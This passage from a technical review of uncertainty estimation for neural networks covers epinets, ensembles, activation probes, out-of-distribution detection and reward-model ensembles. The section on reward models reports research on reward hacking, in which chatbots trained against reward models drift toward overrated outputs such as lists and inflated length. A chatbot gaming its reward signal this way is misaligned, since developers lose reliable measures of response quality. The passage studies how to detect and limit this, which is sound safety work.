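DoLa may also have contributed. Its adjusted probabilities favour truthful answers but are not the best predictors of ordinary web text. A head trained to predict web text can lower its loss by undoing DoLa's adjustments, which would remove the gain in truthfulness even without overfitting. Between the first epoch and the 50th, the MC2 score fell about three-quarters of the way to plain Llama 2's score. This fits the explanation, though overfitting could cause the same fall. Training the same epinet on Llama 2's ordinary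 logits would help separate the two causes.

### What the test leaves open

The scores show only which answers the system chose. Verma and colleagues did not check whether its predictions varied more across z on the questions it got wrong. A warning would depend on that difference, which an epinet could provide without changing any answers. The researchers also did not measure joint log-loss, although they chose an epinet for its better joint predictions. The result is evidence against training a head of this size on 67,000 tokens until it memorises them, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-trained head could serve as a warning signal.

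This particular head would probably have been a poor detector as well, because almost every fact in TruthfulQA would have been new to a head trained on 600 web pages, whether or not Llama 2 had learned it.

TruthfulQA is also an awkward test for any measure of epistemic uncertainty, because a model may have learned popular misconceptions as firmly as true beliefs. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* that uncertainty-based detectors treat such errors as low-uncertainty by design. Questions about events after the model's training would be a fairer test, because the model usually has to invent an answer to them.

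As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published another epinet trained on next-token prediction. The most recent epinets on language models, by Kubík and colleagues, classify sentiment. A similar method, from *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), attaches several LoRA adapters to one frozen language model and calculates the information gain between them at every token. It scores a long attempt at a problem by averaging over only the most uncertain positions, about 7% of the total, so that the many easy tokens don't outweigh the few that matter. As with LoRA-Ensemble, though, each adapter has to process the whole text.

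### Errors that every copy shares

Even a well-trained set of heads would miss some gaps. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied ensembles of complete language models and divided the avoidable part of their loss in two. Pooling the members' predictions removes one part, which equals a measure of how much the members disagree. The other part remains and includes mistakes that all the members make, so disagreement cannot reveal it.

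Disagreement and the remaining error both shrink as models grow, but the remaining error shrinks faster. For one family of models trained on C4, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters would cut the disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore makes up a larger share of the total error in larger models, which is encouraging for ensembles in general.

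The finding on shared training is less encouraging for heads, because ensemble members that began as one partly trained model disagreed less, and their disagreement fell predictably the later they separated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that LoRA ensembles, whose members share a finished model, miss much of the uncertainty. Heads on a frozen base share even more, since their features are identical, but the study did not test the fixed prior networks that help keep the heads' predictions different.

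### Reading gaps from the base model's activations

Ahdritz and colleagues looked for signs of missing knowledge in a model's activations. They took tokens on which a small model, LLaMA 7B, was uncertain and ran the same text through LLaMA 65B. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model was confident and aleatoric if the large model was uncertain too. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone.

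On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's own entropy. Without further training, the probe scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. These figures come from an easier version of the task that excludes borderline tokens. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to 75%.

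The labels are imperfect because the large model's knowledge is also incomplete. If neither model has learned a date, the method counts the uncertainty as aleatoric, and if the large model is confidently wrong, the method counts the token as knowable. Ahdritz and colleagues discuss epinets and cite the Llama 2 study as an example of epinets' limited success, but they did not include an epinet in their comparison.

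Their result is still relevant to the Llama 2 experiment. A linear probe is simpler than an epinet, so its success suggests that the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model contain much of the information a head would need. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of uncertainty, while an epinet has to get the spread in its predictions from the prior network and ordinary text. The probe also worked best on middle layers, whereas most heads take features only from the last layer.

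### Seeing whether a hint changes the prediction

A joint prediction implies how much one answer should change the probability of the next, and several methods measure this change without an index z. They assume that a model's prediction should change when it is given someone else's answer only if the model lacked relevant information.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried this on existing models. They completed a copy of the prompt with one of the model's own candidate tokens, put that copy in front of the original prompt, and checked whether the model then repeated the token with more confidence. For LLaMA 7B, this separated epistemic from aleatoric tokens with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, without any training. For the Pythia models, it did barely better than chance.

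Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to whole answers. They ask a model the same question repeatedly, add its earlier answers to the prompt and measure how far the probabilities shift. If the model has learned the answer, the additions should mostly leave the probabilities unchanged. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) report in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the gains appear mainly on questions with several correct answers and are limited on ordinary questions with only one. This makes sense because nearly all uncertainty is epistemic when only one answer is right, and simpler scores already work.

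Johnson and colleagues build the idea into training. Their model learns from pairs of independent answers to the same prompt, and it can see the first answer while predicting the second. For an answer y, they estimate the variance of its true probability, given what the model knows, as

variance(y) = p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

The head gave the earlier drawing a 90% probability of rabbit at one z and 10% at the other, so p(rabbit) is 0.5 and rises to 0.82 after one rabbit label. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which equals the variance of the rabbit probability across z. Pair training therefore estimates the same quantity as an ENN, but learns it from data instead of relying on a random prior. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions for pairs are well calibrated, this variance equals the average squared error of the model's probabilities, even when the network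 is too simple to fit the data.

They compared the method with an epinet on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that more than 50 people each labelled. The test measured how well each method's variance matched the actual squared error of its probabilities:

| Method | Average predicted variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
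| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pair training, network with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The epinet understated its error almost fivefold. On a harder version with scrambled images, its calibration error was 0.089, lower than the ensemble's 0.134 but far higher than the 0.022 and 0.011 from pair training. Johnson and colleagues deliberately tuned every method for the likelihood of its predictions, not the quality of its variance. This may have hurt the epinet, because its prior scale matters much more for joint predictions than for marginal ones. But developers without repeated labels would face the same difficulty.

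The language test did not include an epinet. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of π, then discarded the statements for which the prediction changed most when the model saw the answer first. When the same number of statements was kept, this method left about as many false ones as filtering by probability or by agreement among samples, or fewer. It sometimes failed on malformed statements, giving confidence scores as high as 10,000 when they should not exceed 1. It also needs two independent answers to each prompt, which ordinary web text rarely provides.

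### Comparing separate models

A common way to detect false answers is to sample several from one model and check whether they agree. Hamidieh and colleagues show that this fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. They compared answers from five models of seven to nine billion parameters, each from a different developer. They compared meanings instead of tokens, which largely avoids counting different wordings of the same answer as disagreement. Among the 5% of answers that were most consistent across a model's own samples, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. Models from different developers share less training history than heads do, but running five of them takes five times the computation of running one.

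*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* estimates a large model's uncertainty using small "draft" models, which take less computation to run and which some chatbots already use to speed up a larger model. Its score combines the disagreement among the drafts with the distance between their average prediction and the large model's. On grade-school mathematics problems, three-billion-parameter drafts detected wrong answers by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUROC of 0.784. TokUR (Zhang et al., 2026), which randomly changes the large model's parameters and runs it three times, scored 0.782. One-billion-parameter drafts scored 0.778 and used 42% less computation than TokUR. The study did not test an ENN.

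Drafts without the special training scored 0.785, so the training did not help detect wrong answers, although it did bring the drafts' estimates closer to the spread of the randomly altered large models. The study also found that drafts with different random starting points agreed almost completely unless each trained on a separate portion of the data. This is a reason to test the bootstrap on heads for next-token prediction, since the Llama 2 epinet did not use it.

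### Learning directly from false statements

Fonseca and colleagues train a detector of false statements on labelled examples rather than inferring falsehood from uncertainty alone. The detector works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Its inputs include how evenly the router spreads its choices, how much the selected subnetworks' outputs differ, and some signals that any transformer provides. To produce the training labels, another language model compares answers with reference documents and marks the false passages.

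The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for individual tokens across five sets of questions, so locating an error was harder than detecting that an answer contained one. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, with a Gemma model, the figures were 0.97 and 0.77. A detector can do well on TruthfulQA even when the model is confidently wrong, because it has learned from examples of false statements rather than relying on the model's uncertainty.

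The mixture-of-experts signals may not be the main reason for these results. A detector that used only ordinary signals scored 0.90 for whole answers on the same Gemma model, and the router's entropy by itself pointed in the wrong direction. Collecting all the signals and running the detector also about tripled generation time. An epinet would add far less computation and need no labels of true and false statements, but Fonseca and colleagues did not use an ENN as a baseline.

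## Can the head flag unfamiliar inputs?

A model can handle unfamiliar inputs by staying accurate on them, by lowering its confidence, or by giving them a score that separates them from familiar ones. An uncertainty head may help with one of these tasks but not the others.

Suppose a classifier of animal photographs receives a picture of a dog in thick fog. The classifier can still get it right, because one of its labels is correct. If the picture shows an animal from none of the training classes, every available label is wrong, and the best the classifier can do is report low confidence or flag the image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the fog a *covariate shift* and the new animal a *semantic shift*.

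A classifier can be less confident on unfamiliar inputs on average and still fail to detect them reliably. If its confidence averages 80% on familiar photographs and 70% on unfamiliar ones, but ranges from 40% to 99% on both, no threshold will separate the two groups well.

### Two measures of detection

Suppose a detector gives five inputs these uncertainty scores:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 |
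| Familiar | 0.8 |
| Familiar | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.4 |
| Familiar | 0.1 |

The unfamiliar input scores higher than the familiar one in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a random score.

The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPR) combines *recall*, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches, with *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct. A threshold just below 0.9 catches one of the two unfamiliar inputs with no false alarms, so precision is 1. Catching the other requires a threshold just below 0.4, which flags four inputs, two of them familiar, so precision falls to 0.5. Averaging these two precision values gives an AUPR of 0.75.

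If we replace each familiar input with ten that have the same score, AUROC stays at 0.67, but catching both unfamiliar inputs now causes 20 false alarms. Precision at that threshold drops to 2/22, and AUPR drops to 0.55. The AUPR of a random score also drops, from 0.40 to 0.06, because it roughly equals the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. An AUPR therefore means little without the AUPR of a random score on the same test.

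### Accuracy and confidence on altered photographs

Osband and colleagues trained epinets on ImageNet, and Lu and colleagues tested them without retraining on three harder sets of images. They compared the epinets with their base ResNets and with ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s.

ImageNet-A contains photographs of objects from the training classes, selected because a ResNet-50 mislabels them. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test photographs with 16 types of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity. The epinet compared with its own base ResNet as follows:

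| Measure | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Similar, and below 10% | Similar |
| Calibration error | Better | Slightly better |
| Marginal log-loss | Slightly better | No better |
| Joint log-loss | Much better | Much better |

The epinet did not help the classifier stay accurate. On ImageNet-A, a larger ResNet improved the marginal log-loss as much as an epinet did. The ensembles were less accurate than either, and adding members did not help. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because every member was a ResNet-50, and the images were selected because that type of network misclassified them.

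On ImageNet-A, the models gave their chosen labels an average probability of 34% to 42%, and they gave wrong answers with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images. Lu and colleagues call these levels reasonable, but the epinet was right less than 10% of the time, so its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 24 percentage points. The epinet made fewer of the very confident errors than the ResNet, and the ensemble made the fewest.

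On ImageNet-C, the models' confidence fell steadily as the corruption worsened, although none of them had trained on corrupted images. The plain ResNets showed the same decline, so the epinet did not cause it.

### Photographs from no training class

The third set, ImageNet-O, is the one that tests detection. Its images belong to none of the 1,000 training classes, and the detector has to distinguish them from ordinary ImageNet test photographs in 200 of those classes. The epinet had a higher AUPR than the ResNet, which beat the ensemble, but Lu and colleagues found that the epinet was not much better than random scoring.

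On average, the ResNets and ensembles were more confident about the ImageNet-O images than about the familiar ones. The epinet did slightly better but still hardly distinguished the two. Lu and colleagues suggest that even a misleading image from a training class has some features of the correct class, which compete with the misleading features and keep confidence moderate. An image from outside the training classes may lack this competition, so a single feature can dominate the prediction.

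ImageNet-O is also an especially hard test for confidence scores, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a training class. The epinet's poor result therefore does not show how well it would flag unfamiliar photographs chosen at random.

The detection score was the highest average probability, not the spread across z, so the test did not use the epinet's measure of epistemic uncertainty. Lu and colleagues report no variance score or information gain for any of the three datasets.

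The joint log-loss is the only measure in the paper that depends on how predictions vary across z. It requires correct labels, so Lu and colleagues could calculate it for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C but not for ImageNet-O. Suppose a model gives the correct label of a photograph a probability of 5%, averaged over z. If the probability is 5% at every z, ten copies of the photograph have a joint log-loss of 30 nats. If it is 50% at a tenth of the values of z and close to zero at the rest, the loss is 9.2 nats. The epinet's large advantage on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C therefore shows that its predictions vary in a way that helps with repeated labels. It doesn't show that the epinet can detect unfamiliar photographs, because detection requires predictions to vary more on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones, and a model can achieve a low joint log-loss without this difference.

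The trained epinets are public, so anyone with the images could calculate the spread on ImageNet-O without training a new model.

### A stronger prior

Lu and colleagues conclude that the epinet's prior contains too little information about what unfamiliar inputs might look like. They propose a stronger prior, which developers could create by training on artificially altered images (*data augmentation*) or altered features. They did not test either approach.

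Tuning on familiar data is unlikely to be enough to make the head flag unfamiliar inputs. Lu and colleagues also rescaled the logits by amounts chosen to improve results on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This made every model worse on ImageNet-A and made the ResNets and epinets worse on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-O it changed the AUPR by less than 2%. Tuning the scale of the prior network may have the same problem, since developers usually choose it with familiar examples too.

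Li and colleagues doubt that any such adjustment can fully solve the problem. They argue that detection requires judging whether an input comes from the same source as the training data, while a classifier's uncertainty is only about which known label is right. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. They argue that using epistemic uncertainty or training on sample outliers does not remove this mismatch.

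Part of their evidence is that a model's features may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is the failure behind feature collapse. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar photographs using the features of four ImageNet models. The classifier could not fully separate them on the harder datasets, even though it was trained on examples of both kinds. An ordinary detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so it should do worse.

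This is a strong argument against expecting perfect detection, but a head may still flag many unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and colleagues' heads did so with pictures of house numbers, but those heads were not epinets, and house numbers look very different from the training photographs.

### Reward models under pressure

Training a chatbot against a reward model naturally exposes the reward model to unfamiliar inputs. The chatbot learns to write whatever scores highly, so its responses drift away from those that human raters compared. If the reward model overrates some of the new responses, the chatbot learns to produce more of them, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An ensemble could limit reward hacking if its members disagreed about the overrated responses.

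Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with ensembles of complete reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5, differing only in random seed, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. On held-out examples similar to the training data, the 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

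The reward models differed much more once one of them was used to select responses. When one picked the best of several responses, models with different pretraining rated its choice clearly lower than models with the same pretraining did. Reward models with the same pretraining therefore tend to overrate the same responses, even at the largest size.

Ensembles reduced the problem. In one test, a reward model picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary summary. A single three-billion-parameter model's choices won 85.3% of the time. Those of an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and those of five with separate pretraining won 90%.

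But even separately pretrained models shared some errors. About 8% of the responses in the human preference data were formatted as lists, but after a chatbot was trained against the ensemble, roughly half of its responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the model was rewarded for quality, and they became shorter and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual consistency. In each case, every member of the ensemble gave the changed outputs higher scores.

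Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate the same way. They add that epistemic neural networks might fail similarly, but they did not test one.

This can happen even with exact Bayesian inference, as the linear model with two features shows. Suppose the first feature is the length of a response, and its weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A response with features (1, 0) scores 1 ± 0.1, and a much longer one with features (5, 0) scores 5 ± 0.5. A cautious developer might subtract one standard deviation from each score, as Eisenstein and colleagues did in one version of their ensembles. The long response would still score higher, with 4.5 against 0.9 for the short one.

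A threshold on the disagreement itself could flag the long response, because its variance is 25 times as large. Disagreement may therefore still work as a warning even when reward hacking occurs. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether combining the scores led to better responses, but did not report how well the disagreement separated familiar responses from unfamiliar ones.

### Errors that heads share

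*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among reward models misses any error they all share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same limit for complete language models. Heads on one frozen base should be especially prone to shared errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison consistent with this, in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads on a shared base.

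Heads that share a base can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten small heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The heads disagreed about pairs of responses in RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. The paper presents this as meaningful variation in what the heads had learned, but disagreement is a useful warning only if it is larger on inputs where the heads are less reliable.

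Another precaution is to train the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that this conservative training does not reliably make later training safer when unfamiliar inputs cause the reward hacking, so developers cannot assume it removes the need to detect such inputs. The paper uses disagreement among three reward models as a proxy for unfamiliarity.

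### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

Disagreement may also shrink as base models get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first considers a large set of networks divided into teams, with predictions averaged within each team. If the networks are independent, the variance between teams of 12 is a twelfth of the variance between single networks. Averaging makes the teams agree more even though the networks have learned nothing more.

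Kirsch tried this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, grouped into ensembles. As the ensembles grew, they disagreed less about pictures of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those pictures slowly fell.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network contains many parts whose outputs it averages in much the same way. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks of various widths on handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, both about digits and about unfamiliar pictures of clothing, although their accuracy was stable. Yet the AUROC for detecting the clothing rose slightly, so disagreement still ranked the inputs at least as well. A warning threshold carried over from a narrower model would miss more unfamiliar inputs, but developers could fix this by setting a new threshold.

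Shrinking disagreement can worsen the ranking. Kirsch cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection of unfamiliar inputs became significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, though not for those trained on digits.

Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, which supports the idea that averaging had hidden the disagreement. But the subnetworks' combined entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy. Kirsch also acknowledges that other explanations for the shrinking disagreement are possible.

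Kirsch also suggests a link with the theory of infinitely wide networks, which are supposed to learn the same function from every random starting point. They do so only if they all start from the same function, such as zero everywhere. Otherwise, each network retains part of its random initial function on inputs away from the training data, and the infinitely wide networks in Zanger and colleagues' proof continue to disagree. A prior network gives a head a similar source of lasting variation. Designers set the prior network's scale directly, so the head's spread need not shrink as the base model grows.

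Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also saw disagreement shrink in complete language models, but there is little evidence about heads. *RewardUQ* compares heads and other methods on reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It scores methods by how often they are confident and right, with a penalty for being confident and wrong. The benefit of larger models tapered off, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. These tests measured accuracy and calibration but did not test whether the methods could detect unfamiliar inputs.

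*RewardUQ* also found that the performance of heads on frozen features depended heavily on the base model. These heads did better on a base already fine-tuned as a reward model. On a general-purpose base, they did worse than methods that also adapt the network's internal layers.

### Distance from the training data

Developers can also build a detector from the base model's features without an index. The most common version measures the *Mahalanobis distance* between an input's features h and the average features μ of the training inputs:

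d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which those features vary little. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An input that differs from the average by 0.5 has a distance of 0.5 if the difference is in the first direction and 5 if it is in the second.

The variance of a linear head has almost the same form as a Mahalanobis distance, except that it measures distance from zero rather than from the training average. In the two-feature example, a Mahalanobis detector could therefore flag the input at (0, 0), where the head assigned no variance. For detection alone, a linear head offers little more than a Mahalanobis distance does, but it has the advantage of also making joint predictions.

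Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, compared several detectors on PEGASUS, a language model that they had trained to summarise BBC news. The unfamiliar inputs were news articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat conversations. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that each detector misses when 5% of familiar inputs trigger a warning:

| Detector | Average AUROC | AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail articles | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
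|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.64 | 0.42 | 63% |
| Entropy of the summary's predictions | 0.79 | 0.60 | 56% |
| Distance to the nearest training inputs | 0.80 | 0.54 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.88 | 0.69 | 40% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.92 | 0.76 | 28% |
| AP-OOD | 0.99 | 0.97 | 5% |

Perplexity is high when the model gives its own summary a low probability. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point. AP-OOD learns which tokens to weight most heavily when it measures distance.

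The Mahalanobis distance did much better than perplexity. Its AUROC was almost 1 for chat conversations but only 0.69 for CNN/Daily Mail articles, which resemble BBC news. Perplexity was worse than chance on those articles. Hofmann and colleagues mention that models trained on BBC articles often summarise CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A model may give a stock sentence like this a high probability, which could explain the low perplexity.

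Averaging a text's features can hide what makes it unusual. Suppose every familiar text has one token with features (1, 1) and another with (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no detector or head that receives only the average can distinguish them. AP-OOD avoids this by working with individual tokens. It still missed 70% of unfamiliar inputs in a test on English-to-French translation, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

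It is also hard to choose which features a distance detector should use. In Li and colleagues' tests on images, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. A *relative* Mahalanobis distance is meant to reduce this problem by subtracting the input's distance to a broad background collection, such as web text, so that ordinary rare wording counts for less and differences specific to the task count for more.

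*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes such distances as signals of familiarity, not of confidence in a response. To catch wrong answers, a developer could instead train a detector on labelled errors, as Fonseca and colleagues did, but such a detector can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), detectors that used the hidden states of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model were trained on two sets of questions and generally did poorly on a third.

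### The missing test on text

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether an epinet's spread can detect unfamiliar text. Kubík et al. and Asghari et al. instead used their uncertainty heads to choose training data.

One obstacle is deciding what counts as unfamiliar. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests detection on images because language models train on vast and often undisclosed collections of text. The problem is easier for a head, because developers know exactly which examples they trained it on. They could train a reward head on one subject and measure the spread of its predictions on another. Gleave and Irving made a similar change when they switched from Reddit posts to news articles, but they did not use disagreement to detect it.

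Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, came closer. They attached 100 heads with fixed prior networks to a two-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, trained them on one preference dataset and measured their disagreement on the varied tests in RewardBench. On average, a head's choice differed from the ensemble's on 19% of pairs. The figure was 13% to 17% for programming problems and 21% to 28% for LLMBar, a set of instruction-following tests that includes deliberately misleading pairs. The ensemble was also less accurate on the group of tests that includes LLMBar (about 73%) than on the group that includes programming (about 90%).

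The heads therefore disagreed more where the ensemble made more mistakes, which is encouraging. But heads easily disagree about any pair whose scores are nearly equal, even if the pair closely resembles their training data. Lee and colleagues did not report the disagreement on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so we cannot tell from their figures whether disagreement would separate familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones.

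Lee and colleagues also tested accuracy on changed text, using online comments and product reviews. An ordinary network scored 56.0% on the hardest group of comments and 53.8% on the reviews. An ensemble of heads scored 58.1% and 54.2%, but these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Giving more weight to the heads that did best on a few labelled examples of the new text did not improve accuracy further. They suggest that the change was outside the range of behaviour that the heads covered, in which case no choice among the heads could have corrected for it.
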